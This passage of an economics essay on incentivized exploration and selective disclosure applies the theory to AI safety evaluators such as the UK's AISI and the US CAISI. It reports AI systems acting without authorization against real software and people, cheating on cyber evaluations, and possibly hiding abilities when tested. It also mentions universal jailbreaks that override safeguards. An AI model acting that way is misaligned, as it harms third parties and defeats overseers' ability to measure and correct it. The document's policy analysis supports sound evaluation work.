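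Bahar and colleagues propose two weaker rules. Both compare the planner's advice with the default, the action that looks best before anyone has tried anything, and both use all the information that the planner has. The stricter rule forbids recommending any action that the planner expects to pay less than the default. The looser rule lets the planner choose at random among several actions, as long as they pay at least as much as the default on average:

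Σ (probability of recommending action i) × E[payoff of action i | planner's information] ≥ E[payoff of the default | planner's information].

In their example, three actions have prior means of 15, 10 and 5, and the first agent gets 8 from the default. The stricter rule allows the planner to recommend the second action but not the third. The looser rule also allows the third with a probability of up to 40 percent, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If the second action turns out to pay 9, its advantage of 1 over the default allows the planner to recommend the third action with a probability of 25 percent and the second otherwise, until somebody has tried the third. If the first agent had got more than 10 from the default, neither rule would allow any exploration.

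With only two actions and deterministic results, neither rule allows more exploration than full disclosure, because the planner can recommend the untested action only when agents who saw the first result would try it anyway. In Kremer and colleagues' example, a thousand agents would lose about 350 in total under either rule, compared with 3.4 under the optimal recommendation policy.

With more actions, the loss from the looser rule depends on the payoffs. If the payoffs of the other actions are equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range and the default is only slightly better, agents lose at most one eighth of the total payoff. But in some cases with 30 actions and payoffs from 0 to 30, they get about a nineteenth of what free exploration would achieve. In other cases of the same size, switching to the stricter rule cuts the payoff more than sixfold.

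These calculations assume that agents follow the advice. Bahar and colleagues also design a policy that self-interested agents will follow. It hides each exploratory recommendation within a block of safer ones and, in large populations, does almost as well as any policy that obeys the looser rule. All of this assumes results without noise, and noisy results would make the rules harder to accept. In a trial comparing two HIV drugs, zalcitabine and didanosine, the first two interim analyses would have suggested that zalcitabine was worse, but the final analysis indicated that it was not. If didanosine had been the default, a planner bound to act on its latest estimate would have had to stop giving patients zalcitabine before learning this.

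The best argument against fiduciary rules is that the agents themselves might reject them. Before learning their place in Kremer and colleagues' line of a thousand, agents would expect a payoff of about 2.60 under the recommendation policy and 2.25 under either fiduciary rule. If they cared only about their own average payoff, they would choose the recommendation policy.

The reply is that people seeking advice already have a place in line, and trust the adviser to consider their own case. Bahar and colleagues accept that the strictest duty may be impossible to relax in areas such as banking and health care. Trials avoid openly breaching it by dividing the roles. The doctor who invites a patient to join does not know which treatment is ahead, and so can make the offer honestly. The committee does know, but it advises the sponsor and has no patients of its own. This protects the doctor's honesty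 more than the patient, who may still receive a treatment that someone has reason to think is worse.

### May early participants bear costs for later ones?

In Kremer and colleagues' example, the recommendation policy leaves the agents who explore worse off than full disclosure would, but makes everyone after them better off. *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees* (Ashby and Machin, 1993) describes a similar conflict in cancer trials. When the evidence begins to favour one treatment, patients about to be assigned the other may want to know, but the wider interest is in a reasonably definitive result.

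One defence of the policy is that early agents are no worse off on average than they would be without a planner. The information they want also came from other people's experience, and if everyone used such information only for themselves, soon no one would produce any more of it.

But the people who bear the burden of exploration do not receive its benefits. A patient who falls ill this year cannot change places with one who falls ill ten years from now. A world without a planner also may not be the right comparison, since the planner exists and could share what it knows without losing anything itself. Investigators comparing keyhole and open surgery for colon cancer released their early quality-of-life results while their trial was still running, citing "ethical obligations to fully inform patients considering enrollment".

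Fleming and colleagues object that these results gave little information about whether the cancer would return, which mattered most. A slightly higher long-term death rate could outweigh a quicker recovery. After short-term results from this and two similar trials were published, keyhole surgery became much more common outside trials, even though nobody yet knew its long-term effects. This is a good reason to withhold results that are likely to mislead, but a weaker reason to withhold reliable results that would simply lead patients to refuse.

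Consent can justify some of the burden on early participants, but only for the kinds of risk they agreed to. New risks may therefore require new consent, and a monitoring committee can stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm. Anyone who discovers a serious hazard, including one posed by an AI system, may likewise have a duty to warn that overrides a promise of secrecy. The recommendation policies in the earlier models have no such limit because they consider only average payoffs. In Kremer and colleagues' example, the sixth agent has to try action 2 when action 1 has a known payoff of nearly 5, even though the payoff from action 2 could be as low as −5. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a bad meal, but the policies would use the same calculation if the worst outcome were death.

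## Agents who return, compete and watch one another

Most of the agents discussed so far act only once, and their choices do not affect what other agents earn. When a few firms try out the same new technology, each acts repeatedly and its choices affect the others' profits. Each can also use whatever the others discover, so it may wait for them to go first. This makes the planner's job harder, but it also gives the planner a new tool, because the planner can refuse information to a firm that will want it later.

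### When agents affect one another's payoffs

Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Exploration*, let several agents act at once. Their main example is a navigation app with so many users that its own advice can cause congestion. In each round a new group of agents arrives, and the planner privately recommends an action to each. The group's choices together are called a joint action. Everyone's payoff depends on the joint action and on an unknown state of the world that never changes. An agent i who is told to take action a must prefer it to any alternative b, assuming that the others follow their own recommendations:

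E[uᵢ(a, others' actions) − uᵢ(b, others' actions) | agent i is told a] ≥ 0.

Agents know neither the past results nor what the others have been told, and the planner can make use of both gaps.

Suppose two new drivers set out each morning. The main road is worth 0.6 to a driver who has it alone and 0.4 to each of two who share it. A side road is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is bad, it is worth 0.1. If it is good, it is worth 0.8 to a driver alone and either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal probability, to each of two who share it.

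A driver alone on the roads would never try the side road, which is worth 0.45 on average, and no information about the main road could change that. With two drivers, the planner can send one to each road, because the driver sent to the side road expects 0.45 there and only 0.4 from sharing the main road.

If the side road proves good, the planner will want to know how well it works with two drivers on it. Sharing it is worth 0.5 to each driver on average, so a driver who knew the other was going there would take the main road and get 0.6. The planner must therefore keep each recommendation private. It can then send both drivers to the side road two thirds of the time and only one, picked at random, the rest of the time. A driver told to take the side road meets the other there in four cases out of five. Compared with taking the main road, the driver loses 0.1 on average in each of those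 four cases and gains 0.4 in the fifth, and so is just willing to go.

Mansour and colleagues call a joint action explorable if some incentive-compatible policy ever recommends it. Whether it is explorable can depend on the state of the world. In one example, a single agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 0.5 or 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 0 or 1, with all values equally likely. The planner can get someone to try action 2 only if the reward for action 1 is 0.5.

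Trying one joint action may make it possible to get agents to try another, so the policy works in stages. For each joint action, the planner calculates the highest probability with which it could recommend that action without giving any agent a reason to disobey. It then combines the resulting policies into one that recommends every joint action whose highest probability is above zero with some chance, runs this policy until all of those actions have been tried, and repeats the calculation with the new results. More information never makes a joint action harder to induce, so agents eventually try every joint action that any policy could get them to try.

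The total loss stays below a fixed amount, however many rounds there are, if the results of each joint action are free of noise. With noisy results, it grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, provided the comparison is with policies that agents prefer to obey by some fixed margin. Both losses are measured against the best that an incentive-compatible policy could do in any round, which may be well short of the best joint action because agents may refuse to take that action. The method also has to consider every joint action, and twenty drivers choosing between two roads have more than a million.

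Agents have less protection when their payoffs depend on one another's actions. An agent who acts alone does at least as well on average by following incentive-compatible advice as by taking the action that looked best at the start. In a group, a planner with its own aims can leave the agents collectively worse off than they would be in the worst equilibrium without a planner. Each agent can still disobey, but the payoff from disobeying depends on what the planner has told the others.

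### Waiting for someone else to try

Agents who stay for many rounds have a reason to free-ride on one another's experiments. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012) study two players who repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*. The risky option sometimes succeeds if it is good and never succeeds if it is bad, so one success proves that it is good.

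Suppose each try costs 1, a success is worth 40, and a good option succeeds 5 percent of the time. The players discount the future by 1 percent a round and at first think the option equally likely to be good or bad. A lone player would give up after 35 failures. Two players who wanted the best joint outcome would give up after 47 failures between them, because both benefit from a success. Both would try for 23 rounds, and then one would try once more. If they had to make the same choice in every round, their best plan would be 24 tries each, or 48 in all.

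If all results are public, however, the two players make only 35 or 36 tries in total. Whoever is due to make the last try knows that nobody will continue if it fails. The other player's future efforts therefore give no reason to make that try, and it must be worthwhile for a player acting alone. The published version of *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2015) shows that even a mediator who coordinates the players cannot get them to continue past this point.

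### How hiding results can reduce waiting

The players can do better if each sees whether the other is trying the option but not the results. In one equilibrium in the 2012 paper, both try the option for 24 rounds without sharing results, and then each says whether they have succeeded. A player who has failed 24 times still gives the option a 23 percent chance of being good, compared with 8 percent if they knew that all 48 tries had failed. A player who stops early never hears the other's results.

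The players lose nothing by telling the truth. A player who has succeeded will keep using the option whatever the other believes. A player who falsely claimed a success would convince the other to carry on for good without reporting anything further, and so would learn nothing from the other. This depends on the players not being rivals, because a firm that would lose sales if a competitor learned of its success has a reason to keep quiet.

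The punishment for stopping early is also questionable. In this equilibrium, a player who sees the other stop concludes that the other has already succeeded, and therefore keeps trying without sharing results. But a player who has succeeded has the least reason to stop. Heidhues and colleagues also construct an equilibrium in which players take stopping as a sign of failure, but the players must be optimistic enough to keep trying for the immediate payoff alone until the results are due. In the example, they must start out about 92 percent sure that the option is good. The published result also requires sufficiently optimistic players, and a chance of success per try that is not too high.

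In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) study two players who cannot communicate. The players take turns, and each can judge the other's results only from whether the other carries on. Because carrying on may mean that the other has succeeded, each player stays more optimistic than the failures alone would justify. The players never make fewer tries than they would if results were public.

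Players may make too many tries. Renault and colleagues rule out the belief that someone who stops must have succeeded, and consider equilibria in which players do not randomize. The number of tries is then at least the best number minus two and at most twice the best number. With the figures above, the best number is 47, so the range is 45 to 94. Such equilibria do not always exist, especially when players are patient. In their 2016 survey, Hörner and Skrzypacz knew of no model in which players experimented too much.

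In Knoepfle and Salmi's model, agents can adopt a technology only once and may wait before doing so. The best policy for these agents withholds only good news. Good news only leads them to do sooner what they would have done anyway, so hiding it harms them less than hiding bad news would. Silence also encourages them, because everyone knows that bad news would have been disclosed.

In *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption*, Ozdenoren, Hoppe-Wewetzer and Katsenos find that competition between two researchers reduces experimentation and that sharing results can increase it. Whether agents should also see one another's effort depends on the kind of news they can receive. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe joint projects in which one success rewards everybody. If only good news can arrive, members work harder when effort is hidden, because when others see a member slack, they stay more optimistic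 and work harder later. If only bad news can arrive, members work harder when effort is visible.

### When agents must pay for information

Sometimes the planner learns nothing from an agent taking an action, and information comes only from agents who investigate before they act. In *Crowd Learning without Herding*, Glazer, Kremer and Perry (2015) give the example of investors on a crowdfunding site, who can research a project or simply copy earlier investors. The site's operator can see who invests, but not who did any research.

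In their model, one of two actions, a or b, is right for everybody and gives a payoff of 1, while the other gives 0. Each agent acts once and can first buy a test. If a is right, the test always points to a. If b is right, it points to b with probability q and otherwise to a, so a result of b proves that b is right. Suppose that q is 0.5, the test costs 0.12, and the two actions are initially equally likely to be right. An agent will then buy the test only if they put the probability that a is right at 76 percent or less.

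Under full disclosure, the first two agents buy the test. If both choose a, the third agent puts the probability that a is right at 80 percent and copies them, and so does everyone after. In one case out of eight, b is right and everyone keeps choosing a. A planner who discounts each later agent's payoff by a further 10 percent would want up to six tests.

The planner can get the third agent to buy the test by sometimes recommending it when it serves no purpose. It recommends testing whenever both earlier agents chose a, and also in 9 percent of the cases where one of them has shown that b is right. This lowers the third agent's confidence in a to 76 percent. An agent who gets a pointless recommendation pays for the test and then chooses wrongly half the time. For the fourth and fifth agents, the planner has to raise the share of pointless recommendations to 22 and 27 percent. For the sixth,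 the waste would outweigh the benefit, so the planner publishes everything after five tests.

Glazer and colleagues show that under the best policy, the planner generally discloses everything while agents are willing to investigate, then hides some of what it knows, and finally discloses everything again. The planner's messages can be public, unlike the recommendations to the two drivers.

Promising an agent information can also encourage research. According to *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, a small amount of research may be worthless by itself because it could never change the agent's decision. It becomes valuable if the agent knows that more information will follow, because the research and the later information together might change the decision.

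### Withholding results from those who contribute none

The planner in Glazer and colleagues' model withholds results to shape what an agent believes about the two actions, so what the agent hears depends on what the planner knows. A planner can also withhold results because of what the agent has done, whatever the results are. This second method works only on agents who will want the results later, whereas shaping beliefs works even on agents who will never return. But it doesn't require the planner to keep anyone unsure which action is best. *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems* (Marlats and Ménager, 2011) studies a simple form of access that depends on behavior, in which two players learn each other's results only if both have paid a fee.

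Suppose four farms can each test a different new seed. A test costs the farm 3, and its result is worth 2 to every farm that sees it. If all four test and share their results, each gains 4 × 2 − 3 = 5. The table shows what one farm gets if the other three test.

| Who sees the results | The farm tests | The farm does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all of them | 5 | 6 |
| Only farms that test see them | 5 | 0 |
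| Farms that do not test see two of the other three | 5 | 4 |

If every farm sees all the results, no farm tests, because a farm's own result is worth only 2 to it, and all four get nothing. If only contributors see them, each farm tests if it expects the others to, but not if it expects to be the only one, since a lone tester would lose 1. The planner can solve this by collecting pledges and starting the tests only once at least two farms have pledged.

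The last row shows that the planner only has to hide one result from a farm that does not test. The planner could also publish warnings about bad seeds and reserve the rest for contributors. If warnings made up half the value of each result, a farm that did not test would get 3, which is still less than 5.

#### When the threat is credible

Suppose three farms have tested and the fourth has not. Showing the fourth farm the results would now raise its payoff by 6 and leave the others no worse off. A planner who cares about the farms' total payoff will want to share the results, and if the farms expect this, none of them will test. The planner in the coin example had the same problem, because its concern for the agents made its promise hard to believe.

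Repetition can help the planner keep the fourth farm out. If giving in once meant that no farm would ever test again, the planner would gain 6 now and lose 20 in every later season. It would then refuse to give in unless it valued each season less than about a quarter as much as the one before.

Rivalry helps only if the contributors control access. Suppose that whenever one farm gains 1 from test results, each of the other three loses 0.1 in sales. A pool of all four still leaves each farm 2.6 better off than if no one tested. Letting in a fourth farm that has not tested would lower each contributor's payoff by 0.6, so they would refuse. But a planner maximizing the total payoff would admit the farm, because the total would rise by 4.2. The planner would exclude it only if each gain of 1 cost the other three farms at least 1 in total, and with rivalry that strong, the farms would be better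 off if nobody tested.

Exclusion also requires that the agent have no other way to learn. If the fourth farm can see what its neighbours plant next year, it can work out much of what they found. Such observation limits exclusion just as leaks limit recommendations. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that waiting is not a problem if a player who stops trying the risky option can never return to it, because that player cannot use what the others discover.

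#### When exclusion wastes information

Exclusion is useful only if it leads someone to contribute. If the fourth farm has no land to spare for a test, excluding it produces no new result and the farm loses 6. The planner may be unable to tell such a farm from one that would rather not contribute, and exempting every farm that claims to have no spare land would encourage others to claim this too.

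Farms may also run useless tests to gain access to others' results. If the fourth farm could only repeat a test that another had already done, it would still pay 3 to see results worth 6, and nobody would learn anything from the repeat. Renault and colleagues describe an equilibrium with the same flaw, in which players continue long after they would have stopped alone because this is the only way to learn the other's results. They reject it because it relies on the implausible belief that a player who stops must have succeeded. A planner bound by an access rule could produce the same waste without that belief, so it would have to judge what a test adds as well as check that it took place.

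### Planners who compete for agents

Agents may also have a choice of planners. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a model by He in which platforms compete for users, who each choose one based on how the platforms explore and make recommendations. If users do not know whether they will arrive early or late, the platforms do best to explore efficiently. If users have some idea, a platform can attract early ones by recommending whatever looks best at the moment, and the data from those users then help it attract later ones.

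In the example from Kremer and colleagues, the early agents who explore would all do better under full disclosure. If they could choose between two planners that differed only in how much they disclosed, they would pick the one that disclosed everything, and the other would lose its explorers. Agents who had no idea of their place in a long line would pick the planner that disclosed selectively.

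He finds that a merger of the platforms can make recommendations more efficient, since a single platform does not have to win early users from a rival. A planner that relies on exclusion must also be the only source of the results. If the three farms that tested gave their results to a second planner who published them, the fourth farm would have no reason to test.

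## Whether a holder of AI evaluation results could induce safety testing

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for weak safeguards against misuse. They publish only part of what they find. A few outside bodies see unpublished results from several developers, much as a travel site sees every guest's review. Such a body could try to act as a planner, using what it knows to get developers to run safety tests that nobody has yet shown to be worthwhile.

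### Who holds the results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body first called the AI Safety Institute, has tested models since 2023. In a statement of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it aimed to publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. It would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game them. It also said it was not a regulator and took no responsibility for developers' decisions to release a model.

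The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s first published results covered five models from major labs under the names red, purple, green, blue and yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, pools two years of results from more than 30 systems and expressly avoids comparing models or developers. Before that report, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its blog post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. One chart in the post compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. Expert testers needed about 40 times as much effort to get around the later system's safeguards against biological misuse.

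A developer can still learn something useful from pooled results. AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These are techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. The finding doesn't single out any company, but a developer whose model AISI has never tested can infer that a search for a universal jailbreak in that model would probably succeed.

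By 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was also naming the models it evaluated. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A September post reports that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software that other people rely on, without authorization, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

AISI depends on developers' goodwill for this access because it has no legal power to make them share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports from September that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. In October, the British government proposed a legal clause that, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign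 AI firms* (Smith, 2026), would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) still listed the lack of statutory access to models among the gaps in British law.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so it can see abilities that ordinary users cannot. It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that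 its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

American policy on AI evaluations became more secretive in the summer of 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed in June, set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Officials are to share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Later that month, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that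 CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, and asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing. In July, the AI Security Institute published an assessment of the model Kimi K3 that it had done jointly with CAISI. But by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

The EU and California collect safety information from AI companies by law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU AI Office a safety framework, which is a policy on how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs, and a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. A framework describes how a company plans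 to test its models but doesn't include the results. Signatories to the Code also commit to sending the AI Office a report on each model's risks. In California, developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and confidentially send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. From 2027, that office must publish anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents every year.

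Private evaluators can also see several developers' models. The nonprofit METR has access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that such access usually depends on individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether its findings are made public. Stelling and colleagues mention that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, has analysed what companies' safety frameworks have in common. Those frameworks, however, were already public.

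AISI and CAISI are therefore the closest to the planner in the theory. They hold detailed results from rival developers and have wide discretion over what to tell those developers. They cannot order a developer to run a test, so they would benefit from being able to persuade it to run one.

### Ten developers and an unproven test

In this application, the agents are ten developers and the action is an unproven kind of safety test, such as a new check for whether a model hides its abilities when it recognizes a test. The payoff is the test's value to the developer, minus the staff time, computing power and delay it requires. The planner is a body like AISI that holds results from earlier uses of the test.

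The numbers can be the same as in the film example. A useful test is worth 1 to each developer, and any test costs 0.5. Of 1,000 new tests, 450 are useful, and the planner already knows from its results that 90 of those are useful.

The planner recommends each of the 90 proven tests to all ten developers. On these numbers, it can recruit at most 47 percent of developers on average for each of the other 910. It can therefore recommend each of those tests to five developers chosen at random, except in about a quarter of cases, when it has to choose four.

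The planner may need fewer explorers than a film platform, which wants many because most viewers give no feedback, whereas a developer can write up everything a test found. If one trial is enough to show whether a test is useful, the planner can recommend each unproven test to a single developer. A recommended test then has a 70 percent chance of being useful, so developers gain on average by following the advice instead of just breaking even. But the planner has to learn the result, and a developer that finds an embarrassing fault may want to keep it quiet, so the planner would need the developer to promise to report the result before giving the advice.

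With only ten recipients, developers could also tell proven tests from unproven ones by sharing the advice they received, because proven tests are recommended to everyone and unproven tests to about half. If a developer asks one rival and the rival has not received the same advice, the test must be unproven. It then has only a 40 percent chance of being useful, so the developer drops it. If the rival has received the advice, the chance rises to about 60 percent and both go ahead. If the ten developers shared their advice in five pairs, about two of them would still try each unproven test, instead of nearly five. If all ten shared their advice, nobody would try it. The version with a single explorer fails even more easily, because that developer would drop the test after asking any one rival.

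The planner could treat each pair as one agent by giving both members the same advice. But as developers talk more, these groups grow until the advice is effectively public.

If the advice is public, developers can't learn more by comparing what they were told. The planner can recommend every proven test to all ten developers, and each unproven test to all ten with a probability of 47 percent. As before, developers are just willing to follow. But all ten then run the same unproven test when one might have been enough, and in the other 53 percent of cases nobody runs it.

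The planner could avoid the duplication by publicly naming one developer to go first, whether or not the test is proven. That developer would be as willing as before to run the test. But nine developers would have to wait for advice on proven tests, even though the planner could have given them that advice immediately. If a proven test detects a dangerous fault, the delay could cause harm. This method also leaves 53 percent of the unproven tests untried.

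### Tests that mainly benefit other people

These calculations assume that a useful test is worth 1 to the developer that runs it. A recommendation can change what a developer believes about a test, but not what the developer wants. The table shows what happens if a useful test is worth less to developers and everything else stays the same.

| Value of a useful test to the developer | Developers, out of ten, that the planner can recruit for an unproven test |
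|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or less | 0 |

Developers don't consider a test's benefit to everyone else when deciding whether to run it. No developer would run a test worth only 0.4 to them, even if it could prevent a pandemic and there were proof that it works. No message from the holder of the evaluation results could change that, just as no reviews could sell the restaurant's new dish.

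Some safety tests benefit the developer, since a company would rather fix a security hole before its customers or attackers find it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and NIST says that CAISI's agreements lead to voluntary product improvements. Developers have submitted models though no law required them to, which suggests that they value some of these results, but they may also have wanted good relations with the governments.

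Other tests may leave the company that runs them worse off. Stelling and colleagues describe a well-designed safety framework as one that requires a developer to strengthen its safeguards, or pause if it cannot, when there are signs that a model has become dangerous. A developer can avoid that expense by not running the tests. In practice the obligation may be weak, because most of the twelve frameworks they examined use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A weak obligation reduces the expense of discovering a danger, but it also makes the discovery less likely to protect anyone.

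Governments can make tests more valuable to developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of government purchases and clarifying which AI risks insurance covers. If such measures raised the value of a useful test from 0.4 to 0.9, the planner could recruit two or three developers for each unproven test. But if they raised it above 1.11, developers would try unproven tests without any advice. In this example, persuasion matters only when a useful test is worth between 0.5 and 1.11 to the developer, because below that range developers refuse unproven tests even when advised to try them.

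### Developers who wait, and planners who can test

Developers may prefer to let others try an unproven test first. If they could wait for truthful advice and were as patient as the agents in Che and Hörner's example, the planner could recruit less than one developer for every five such tests.

A developer that is about to release a model has less time to wait, so the planner could give its advice just before releases, though this may leave little time to act on it. Some external reviewers get no access before release or less than a week, while others get more than 20 working days. A test that takes months would need to begin much earlier, when the developer loses little by waiting.

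Large developers can also try new tests on their own models without asking anyone. They have money and expert staff, and they expect to release more models, so they can use what they learn. But they cannot see their rivals' results. The AI Security Institute found that the effectiveness of safeguards can vary greatly between developers and between kinds of harmful request. A test that finds nothing at one company may therefore be valuable at another, and only a body that sees both companies' results can know this. But this variation also weakens the case for a single explorer, because one developer's result may be weak evidence of how useful the test would be to the other nine.

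The planner may also be able to do the exploring. Waze needs drivers to measure a road, whereas AISI and CAISI run their own tests on models. If they have access to a model, they can try a new test on it without persuading the developer to run it. Persuasion is more useful for tests that require something only developers have, such as training records, employees or the models they use internally. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use, information security and the way companies make safety decisions, as well as released products. A planner may also lack the staff to do all the testing. In 2024, AISI said it could not evaluate every released model.

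Even the planner's own results may be unreliable. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also found that giving agents more computing power changes how capable they appear. A test that seems useless may have been run with too little computing power, or the model may have cheated. Results also go out of date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and AISI later found that the pace had increased. In the ten-developer example, a test is permanently useful or useless, but a real test that found nothing last year may find something today.

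### Signs of danger

When the planner recommends proven and unproven tests in the same words, it hides whether anyone has found a test useful. Hiding that a test is unproven endangers no one. But a safety test often proves useful by finding a fault in somebody's model, so the planner may also be hiding that fault, which is much more serious. If other models are likely to have the same fault, a recommendation to run the test is a poor substitute for a warning, and the public learns nothing from it.

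Open warnings would make it harder for the planner to persuade developers to run unproven tests. A warning shows developers that a test is proven, so that test no longer helps make advice on unproven tests credible. If the planner openly warns developers about the findings behind half of the proven tests, it can recruit only 2.4 developers for each unproven test, instead of 4.7. If it does so for all of the proven tests, it can recruit none.

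The conflict is easier to manage if one trial is enough, because the planner could then openly warn about almost four fifths of the proven tests and still recruit one developer for each unproven one. However, the findings that require a warning are probably the ones developers most want to know about, so the remaining advice would be less valuable than this calculation assumes.

A planner can warn that a safeguard fails without explaining how to defeat it. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security should stay confidential. Withholding such details protects the public, but hiding the failure itself would only make the planner's other recommendations more persuasive. Clinical trial monitoring committees also keep results secret, but they can stop a trial when a treatment proves harmful.

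Transparency laws further limit the planner, who cannot excuse a developer from reporting a serious incident to California or from telling the EU about a model's risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends still more disclosure, including through whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and a system for reporting harm after models are in use. Each would give developers another way to learn what the planner had withheld.

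### Whether developers could trust the planner

AISI's 2024 policy of publishing a select portion of its results lets it decide whether to publish each result after seeing it, so the policy is not a commitment. To act as a planner, AISI would have to state how often it recommends unproven tests and let someone check.

Developers could not tell from their own experience whether the planner was following its rule. Under the rule for recruiting about five developers, half of the tests recommended to each developer turn out to be useful. If the planner instead recommended every test to everyone, 45 percent would be useful. A developer would need several hundred tests to distinguish these rates reliably, and by then many of the tests would be obsolete. An independent auditor could do better by checking the planner's records to confirm that it had chosen developers at random.

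Outsiders have little opportunity to check the American system. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for information. Participating companies may know the rules, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials follow them.

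The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for the most capable models and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. These centres could also check a planner's random draws, though the proposal is about assessing models.

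The planner's other interests could also make its advice less credible. A government institute that wants as much safety testing as possible has a reason to exaggerate how useful a test is, like the planner who ignores the coin toss for the sake of later agents. One that depends on developers' goodwill is tempted instead to avoid recommending tests they would dislike. According to ABC News, CAISI's staff answer to the White House, which has raised doubts about their independence. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Developers may hesitate to share bad results with a government that can do this, and may treat its recommendations as orders.

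The planner must also handle models safely. In 2026, the AI Security Institute published an account of a cyber test it ran in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later described changes to its security. The incident gives developers a reason to worry about handing over models with reduced safeguards, though the institute's openness about it is some evidence of honesty.

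Antitrust law may limit what an intermediary can pass on. The law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and exchanging commercial plans through a third party can be evidence of such an agreement. Pooled results from past safety tests are less sensitive than release dates or research budgets. A planner would take a greater legal risk if it advised all ten developers to delay their models until they had finished a test. But companies that are wary of discussing their plans with rivals are also less likely to compare the planner's recommendations, which would help keep those recommendations private.

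### Publishing everything, or requiring tests

The planner could more simply publish all results or require developers to run tests. The table compares these two options with recommendations, using the earlier example of ten developers and 1,000 new tests. The comparison assumes that one trial shows whether a test is useful, that developers report their results, and that they neither wait nor share information with each other.

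| Policy | Trials of unproven tests | Useful tests identified, out of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all results | 0 | 90 |
| Privately advise one developer per unproven test | 910 | 450 |
| Privately advise about five | 4,300 | 450 |
| Publicly advise all ten, 47 percent of the time | 4,300 | 260 |
| Require one developer to run each test | 910 | 450 |
| Require all ten to run each test | 9,100 | 450 |

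Privately advising one developer to test works as well as ordering one to, but only under these favourable assumptions. An order still works if developers share information or would rather wait, and it leaves the planner free to warn them openly about every danger it finds. An order also works if a useful test is worth only 0.4 to the developer, in which case no developer would voluntarily run even a proven test, whatever the planner recommended or published.

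A holder of evaluation results needs legal power to order developers to run tests. The American executive order does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and notes that one proposed law would require evaluation of certain models before release. In Britain, the proposed clause would give the government power to test systems, which is different from the power to make developers run an unproven test themselves.

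A developer can also obey an order without doing the test well. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become box-ticking. A developer that expects to benefit from a test has more reason to run it carefully. Regulators may find it hard to justify requiring a test that nobody has shown to be useful, and a rule that names a particular test may soon be out of date. Persuasion has these advantages over orders only for tests that developers have some reason to want.

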